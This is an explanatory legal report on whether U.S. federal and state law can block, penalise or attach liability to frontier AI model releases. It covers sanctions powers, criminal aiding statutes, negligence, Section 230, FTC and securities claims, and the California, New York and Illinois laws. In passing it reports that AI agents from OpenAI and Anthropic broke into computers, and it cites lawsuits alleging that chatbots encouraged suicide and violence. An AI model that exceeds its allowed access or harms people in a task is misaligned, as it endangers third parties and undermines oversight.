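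On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required. The statute does let an agency head delay notice when the need is urgent. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would likely take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

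If the ruling stands, it could affect releases indirectly. The Pentagon could use its contracts to require developers to show it new models early or delay a launch on request. A developer that refused could still release its model but might lose its military business, and under the majority's reasoning it would have trouble challenging that loss as unconstitutional retaliation. It would have a better argument against a full supply-chain designation, because a public launch does not by itself make the copy in government systems less reliable.

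### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies more readily to hosted access than export law does, because it can cover services. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government could therefore probably bar an American company from providing a frontier model to Russian users.

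It would be much harder to stop the company from serving Americans, because a chat with a customer in Ohio ordinarily involves no foreign interest. The government might point to a developer's foreign shareholders or argue that any public release will reach foreigners. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject such a stretched reading if the government used it to make American companies submit to model reviews. The Supreme Court had already struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA, but that ruling concerned import taxes, so it supports their view only by analogy.

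IEEPA also has an exception, often called the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from using the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020, two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of this exception.

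A developer could argue that weights are information in a file, much like a film on a disc. Harvard Law Review considers Fable and its answers "arguably informational materials", and Legion LegalTech made that argument in its June lawsuit. The government could reply that people use weights to run a machine rather than read or watch them. It could also invoke the exception's carve-out for some security controls, such as those against weapons proliferation.

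The Treasury's version of the exception protects materials that already exist. That would include finished weights but not answers the model has yet to write, so the exception may offer more protection to a developer that publishes its weights than to one that sells hosted access.

### Foreign technology and emergency shutdowns

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 under IEEPA, lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology that a foreign adversary's companies design, make or supply, if the security risk is unacceptable. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and could try something similar with a Chinese AI model.

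The order is poorly suited to blocking an American company's own model because, as Harvard Law Review notes, it targets imports rather than exports. An American developer that built its model on a Chinese company's open weights would face more legal risk, since Commerce could argue that an adversary's company had partly designed the product.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to shut a model down, because it lets the president close radio stations and some electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues suggest that "devices" might include computers and servers, which would let the president take a hosted model offline, but they consider this use unlikely. Congress had radio in mind, and Ball and Frazier dismiss the act as a basis for reviewing models.

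### Secret inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in patent applications. If a defense agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order can cover work that a private company did without government money. It normally lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An applicant who willfully discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. The act also lets owners seek compensation.

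A model's weights would rarely appear in a patent application, but a new architecture or training method might. If a secrecy order covered the architecture, the developer could hardly publish the weights with the code needed to run them, because the code would reveal the invention. Hosted access would probably reveal much less. A developer can avoid the risk by not applying for a patent, so the act would do little to stop a company determined to publish. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any order already covers AI work, because the applications stay secret.

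### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act is harder for a developer to avoid. It defines "restricted data" to include all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". On this view, even someone who works out a weapon design from public physics may hold restricted data.

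A person who discloses it commits a crime if they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe the disclosure will do either. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, as the government did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

A model might contain restricted data because its developer trained it on leaked documents and it can reproduce them. It might also combine public physics and engineering into design details that the government has never declassified. That case is harder because nobody can read the design in the weights, and the developer may not know the model can produce it until someone asks for it. It is unsettled whether a file that yields restricted data only in response to the right prompt is itself restricted data. Bullock and colleagues think the government is somewhat unlikely to use the act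 to license AI models without new legislation.

A developer that hosts its model could block the dangerous answers and keep the model running. If it published the weights, users could run the model without any separate filter. The government would therefore have a stronger reason to seek a court order before an open-weight release.

### The powers compared

None of these powers depends on how a model ranks against its competitors.

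| Power | Trigger | Likely reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | National defense need | Military gets served first | Does not forbid other sales |
| DPA allocation | Defense need, plus scarcity findings for civilian goods | Perhaps scarce computing power | Weights are not scarce |
| DPA information-gathering | Need for information to administer the act | Reports and test results | No power to block a launch |
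| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Service to foreign users | Informational materials; domestic customers |
| Executive Order 13873 | Unacceptable risk from an adversary's technology | Chinese or Russian models | Poor fit for American models |
| Communications Act § 606(c) | Proclaimed emergency | Perhaps servers | Congress wrote it for radio |
| Supply-chain designation | Written finding of risk to government systems | Government purchases and contractors' work | Does not cover public sales |
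| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent application that a defense agency finds harmful to disclose | The invention in the application | Developer need not apply |
| Restricted data | Nuclear weapons information | Court order against disclosure | Narrow subject; First Amendment |

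## Could a release lead to prosecution or a lawsuit?

A release could lead to either, but a lawsuit is much more likely than a prosecution. The federal crimes that come closest to covering a release generally require that the developer know of or intend particular wrongdoing, and a company that offers a general-purpose model to everyone usually does neither. Negligence requires neither knowledge nor intent, so a developer may have to pay for harm that it should have foreseen but didn't. Families and state attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

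### What prosecutors would have to prove

None of the main federal criminal statutes mentions releasing an AI model. A prosecutor would have to charge the release under a law in Title 18 of the U.S. Code on bombs, biological weapons, terrorism or hacking.

| Section | What it forbids | What the defendant must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing such information | Intends a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient does |
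| 175 | Developing, transferring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organization do so | Acts knowingly |
| 2339A | Providing material support for any of a long list of crimes | Knows or intends that the support is for such a crime |
| 2339B | Providing material support to a designated foreign terrorist organization | Knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism |
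| 1030 | Breaking into computers, or sending code that damages them | For the main offenses, intends the access or the damage |
| 2 | Aiding and abetting any federal crime | Intends to help the crime succeed |

Section 842(p) comes closest to covering a model that can teach people to build weapons, and a violation carries up to 20 years in prison. In 1995 the Senate approved a version covering anyone who distributes bomb-making information and "intends or knows" that it will be used for a federal crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). A developer with hundreds of millions of users might know statistically that someone will use the information that way. Under the narrower version that Congress passed in 1999, the developer must either intend the violence or know that the person receiving the information plans a violent crime.

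If a chatbot answered someone who had just announced such a plan, the answer alone would not give the developer the required knowledge, so prosecutors would look for an employee who had read the conversation. One employee may be enough, because courts can hold a company guilty of crimes its employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit.

Model weights are not a biological agent, so under section 175 a developer could realistically be guilty only of helping someone else. The material-support laws fit better because they define support to include "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", which probably covers both weights and hosted access. A developer's main protection under these laws is therefore not knowing who its dangerous users are.

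That protection is weakest under section 2339B. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of knowingly supporting a terrorist group without intending to further its attacks. A company that knowingly sold such a group an account could be guilty even if the group used the model only to translate leaflets. Posting weights publicly is harder to describe as providing them to any one group.

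Releasing a model is not in itself a break-in under section 1030, the computer-intrusion statute. The June 2026 executive order tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, which covers attackers rather than the developers of their tools. But a developer's own agents can also break into computers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. If no employee asked for a break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. Their case would be much stronger if staff had noticed the intrusion and let the agent continue.

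### When does selling a general tool become aiding a crime?

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard to treat the supplier of a widely available product as an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a civil antiterrorism law. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and failed to remove its accounts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, which had treated the group like their billion other users.

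In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepted that the makers knew some such sales took place. But the opinion said an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal use of its goods, even if it knows some buyers will misuse them. To be liable, the merchant must take steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own".

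Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, after federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

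A developer that releases a model for general use resembles the gun makers much more than the pharmacy. Weak safeguards probably would not change this, because the Court treated a failure to prevent misuse as an omission, which rarely counts as aiding a crime. Knowing from tests that a model can hack is also different from knowing that a particular person is about to use it to hack.

The comparison with Twitter is less favorable to developers because Twitter carried messages that its users wrote, whereas a model may plan an intrusion and write the code for it. In civil cases, courts consider how knowingly the defendant helped and how substantial the help was "in tandem", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), so more of one can make up for less of the other. A victim could argue that a model's help was so substantial that the developer should be liable even if it knew less about the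 attack, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

*Taamneh* interpreted one antiterrorism law, but *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that the ruling could clarify the rule wherever a statute leaves "aiding and abetting" undefined. The Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. It held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

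A developer can lose that protection through its marketing. Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, sold a program for controlling computers remotely. The program had many lawful uses, but he sold it on a hackers' forum and admitted knowing that some buyers intended to use it maliciously. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison for aiding computer intrusions. A developer that advertised its model to criminals, or fine-tuned it for one of them, would risk similar charges.

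A warning about a particular user can also matter. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that the company's system had flagged him. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The case is civil, but a prosecutor would look for the same kind of warning. A company also cannot protect itself by refusing to look, because courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact it strongly suspects as knowledge.

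A company that hosts its model can see what users type, so it has many chances to learn that someone is using the model to commit a crime. Publishing the weights is less likely to make the developer an accomplice, even though it can't be undone, because the developer usually never learns who is using them.

Developers may be easier to prosecute under state criminal law, because some state crimes require only recklessness or gross negligence. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a California wildfire. An AI developer would be harder to convict if another person deliberately used its model to kill, because courts often treat that person's choice as the legal cause of the death.

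Florida may test how far state law goes. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). He also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). His call for new penalties suggests some doubt about how much existing laws cover.

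### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided

The leading civil cases concern what chatbots said to vulnerable people, not how capable the models were. They matter here because they raise the question of whether a model is a "product". If it is, an injured person may be able to sue under strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

Courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one.

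In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

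Conway also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component and helped build it into the app. A developer that helps customers put its model into their software could face the same claim. A developer that only posts the weights would have a better defense, since it doesn't help build other people's products.

*Garcia* never reached a trial or an appeal. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

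The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. This matters because people who challenge a product's design often have to show that a safer one was feasible. The family also argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a different test of defect that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses.

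In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in October and expects them to be added to the coordinated cases. The question of whether OpenAI is responsible was still open when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the proceedings.

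One dispute comes closer to the misuse of a powerful model, because someone other than the user was harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A California state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a separate federal case concerns his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

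The other case arose from the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges in federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. They filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026, and many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had settled in August.

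Florida, which had sued in June, went further on September 28, when Attorney General Uthmeier asked a judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). If a judge granted this request, an ordinary civil case could block a model that no statute forbids. But judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff is likely to prove, and a ban on developing new models seems much too broad a remedy for harm done by an existing chatbot.

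### Does a developer owe anything to a stranger?

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it by acting unreasonably. The breach must also have caused an injury that the law compensates.

People generally have a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm. But if a criminal uses a released model to injure someone, the developer caused the injury only indirectly, and courts often excuse a company whose product merely made a crime possible. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many judges follow, a defendant can still be liable if the risk of someone else's misconduct is what made the defendant's own conduct negligent.

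California's Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after his car and forced another driver onto the highway divider, killing him. The court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest.

New York's highest court was more protective of gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), holding that they owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers had little control over who got the guns. An AI developer would cite *Hamilton*, and the argument would be stronger for open weights than for hosted access, where the developer keeps control. A victim could reply that the developer gave up that control by choosing to publish the weights.

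*Smith & Wesson* helps developers less in civil suits than in criminal cases. Mexico had to argue that the gun makers were accomplices because a 2005 law protects them from ordinary negligence claims over the criminal misuse of guns. No federal law gives AI developers similar protection, so a company that knows too little about its users' plans to be an accomplice can still be sued for negligence.

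Whether the developer acted unreasonably depends on what it knew and what precautions it could have taken. Its own safety tests, including any that state law requires it to summarize, may show that it knew of the danger. A victim could also point to competitors such as Anthropic, whose restricted release of Mythos is some evidence that holding back a dangerous model is practical. The developer could answer that defenders also need a model that finds security flaws, and that delaying the release would leave those flaws open longer.

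A developer can argue that it didn't cause an attack because the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. This defense is harder to make for the most capable model in the world if the attack needed its extra ability. If rivals catch up within months, the developer can use the defense again for later attacks.

### Why Section 230 may not help

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. In September 2026 a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to dismiss, for now, claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it contained scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

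A model's answer is different because the developer's own system composes it. The statute does not protect a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A developer could argue that the user's prompt and the training data came from other people, and that the model only rearranges them. That argument might work for an answer that repeats a web page word for word, but it seems weak for new attack code.

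The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the Supreme Court declined to clarify Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided on the same day as *Taamneh*. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. His remark isn't law, and the question remains unsettled.

For open weights, Section 230 may matter more to the host than to the developer. A site such as Hugging Face could argue that someone else provided the files it stores, but a developer could not argue that about weights it trained itself. Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

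### Promises to customers and investors

A developer's statements about safety create a separate risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. The FTC could easily bring a similar case against a developer that advertised its model as unable to assist cyberattacks after its own tests had shown that it could.

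A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits must not outweigh the injury. After hackers stole guests' data from the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that Wyndham could still face an unfairness claim, even though the hackers had committed the crimes. Wyndham had failed to secure its own customers' data, so applying the law to a release that helps criminals attack someone else's customers would extend that ruling considerably.

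The FTC has recently become more cautious about such extensions. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that Rytr had supplied the means for deception. In December 2025 the commission canceled its order against the company under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had objected from the start to punishing a company because some people might misuse its general tool.

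The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can ask a federal court for an injunction when it believes a company is violating the law "or is about to" do so. In principle, it could therefore seek an injunction before a launch that relied on a false safety claim, though it would not have that ground if the company advertised the same model honestly.

Companies listed on a stock exchange must also avoid misleading investors. Shareholders who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but silence alone does not.

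A developer that warns investors its model "could" be misused, when it already has evidence of serious misuse, would risk a shareholder lawsuit like the one against Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed the private data of people who used its social network. Alphabet then told investors in its next reports that the risks it faced had not changed in any important way. A federal appeals court revived the shareholders' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million.

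The rules are stricter for a company that has just sold shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important error or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company knew of it.

### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a publicly traded company's tests show that its new model can break into a well-defended network with almost no human help. No other model can do this. The company releases it anyway, and two months later someone with no connection to the company uses it to encrypt a hospital's records. The hospital spends $40 million on recovery and loses business, and a patient dies because an ambulance has to go to another hospital.

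The attacker has clearly violated section 1030, but the developer has not unless prosecutors can prove that it intended to help. Malicious code is neither an explosive nor a biological agent, so sections 842(p) and 175 don't apply. Section 2339B could apply only if the attacker belonged to a designated terrorist group.

Section 2339A is associated with terrorism, but it could apply more widely. The crimes on its list include damaging a computer in a way that impairs medical care, apparently whatever the attacker's motive, and the model could count as support for such a crime. But the developer would have to know or intend that someone was going to use the model for one, and test results about its abilities do not establish that. The evidence of knowledge would be much stronger if the developer hosted the model and its security team saw the attacker probing hospitals but left the account open.

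The patient's family has the strongest lawsuit, because the tests showed the danger and the developer cannot say that the attacker would have used another model. The hardest part of the case is holding the developer legally responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, and a court could follow either *Weirum* or *Hamilton* on that issue. The family would also have to prove that the attacker used this model and needed its unusual ability. The developer's logs might prove both if it hosted the model, but if it released the weights, the evidence may be on a computer that nobody finds.

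The hospital has more money at stake but a weaker negligence claim. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the defendant has not injured the plaintiff or damaged its property. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The hospital would argue that scrambled records count as damaged property, but the law on that question is unsettled. The developer would also blame the hospital if it had failed to install security updates.

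Section 1030 also lets victims of hacking sue, but it excludes claims for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. The hospital could sue the attacker under it, but probably not the developer.

To win a product liability claim, the family would have to persuade the court that the model is a product and then show that it was defective, even though it did not malfunction. The family's best argument is that a safer design was feasible, such as a model that refuses to attack real networks. This argument is stronger against a hosted model, because the developer can maintain its safeguards. If the attacker had stripped the safeguards from downloaded weights, the developer would argue that someone else had changed the product, and the family would reply that the industry expects users to do this. The family would find it hard to link a failure to warn to the death, since a warning would not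 have deterred the attacker. Any ban on hacking in the model's license would bind users who accepted the license, but not the patient or the hospital.

The family and the hospital cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. The FTC's case would be straightforward if the developer had told customers that the model was safe from such misuse. Without a false claim, the FTC would have to argue that the release itself was unfair, and the model's benefits to defenders would count in the developer's favor.

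If the developer's share price fell after the attack, investors would look for public statements that the test results made misleading. Finding one would be the hardest part of their case. Publishing the results before the launch would largely protect the developer from investors' claims and from a deception claim, but it would also make it easier for the patient's family to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

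## What do state laws require, and can Washington override them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. None of them bars a developer from releasing a model on the grounds that it is too capable or too dangerous. They mostly require developers to publish safety plans and test summaries and to report serious incidents. A large developer also breaks the law if it releases a model in violation of its own published plan. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but he can't cancel them himself. That would take an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling.

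### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois use California's two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These terms appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

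For a large developer, the main terms are as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required now | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
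| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

None of these duties depends on how a model ranks.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a safety framework how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading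 the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what it does in response, and how it reviews both before deploying the model. The law lets the company decide these matters and does not set a level of risk at which a release must stop.

The transparency report that accompanies a new model works the same way. In it, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, give their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already tend to publish with a new model. The results don't have to be good. A developer could report that its model gave testers expert-level help with a biological weapon and release the model the same day, as long as the report was truthful and the framework didn't rule out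 the release.

A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the law, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

After release, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.

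So SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, though a developer cannot lawfully release a new frontier model without publishing the report. A more demanding California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to CSIS.

### New York's lost ban

New York came closer to forbidding some releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a license or other official approval, and the state could have challenged that judgment in court.

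Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers reportedly agreed to amend it when they returned in January, according to A&O Shearman. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The amendment replaced the whole 2025 article with a new one that does not contain the ban or any other provision barring a release because of the risk the model poses. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also has lower fines than the original proposal and leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

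The ban may technically have been in force for about a week. The 2025 act was to take effect on March 19, ninety days after it became law. The amendment that moved the date to January 1, 2027 did not become law until eight days later.

The final act follows California's closely, with a few stricter terms. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

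Under one section, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the program's running costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and must be renewed every two years.

This is registration rather than preclearance, because the company must provide details about itself, not about what its model can do. Nothing in the section lets the office reject a complete filing because the model looks dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A company that launched without registering and filed 100 days later could owe $100,000 for the delay, which would do little to deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

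The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider requiring more reports. A rule requiring the office's approval before a release would go well beyond that, and a court would probably strike it down.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. CSIS reports that California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill.

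The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

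The audit checks whether the company has followed the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the quality of its internal controls. It doesn't determine whether a particular model is safe to release. A developer doesn't have to wait for the auditor before launching a model, and a bad report doesn't take an existing model off the market. But the report could give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its own framework.

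In Illinois, the duty to publish a report with each new model begins on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework does not begin until 2028. For a year, large developers must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They will presumably use the one they wrote for California.

Illinois has almost the same registration rule as New York, with the same fine of $1,000 a day. Developers file with the state's emergency management agency and renew every year. As in New York, a large developer may not release a frontier model until it has filed and paid, but the state has no power to block a release based on the model's capabilities.

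John Bailey defends this general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a state could learn from a developer's own report that a model was dangerous and still have no power under these laws to stop its release.

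### When a company's own promise binds it

The strongest restraint in all three laws is the rule that a large developer must comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to deploy a model that can carry out major cyberattacks until two outside teams have failed to break the model's safeguards. If the company launches such a model after testing by only one team, it violates the law even if nobody is harmed. If it also tells the public that it followed the framework, that is probably a second violation.

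In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project cannot enforce the law itself.

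The rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework has to describe how the company reviews risks before deployment, but it doesn't have to commit the company to withholding any model. A developer that writes "we will consider further safeguards" is much harder to catch violating its framework than one that names a test its model must pass.

A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could drop a safeguard on January 14, launch the model on January 15, and publish the change as late as February 13. That would be risky because, if the old framework was still on the company's website at launch, the state could argue that the company was misleading the public about its compliance.

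The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. The state could try to count several violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the laws do not clearly limit how many it can pursue for a single day.

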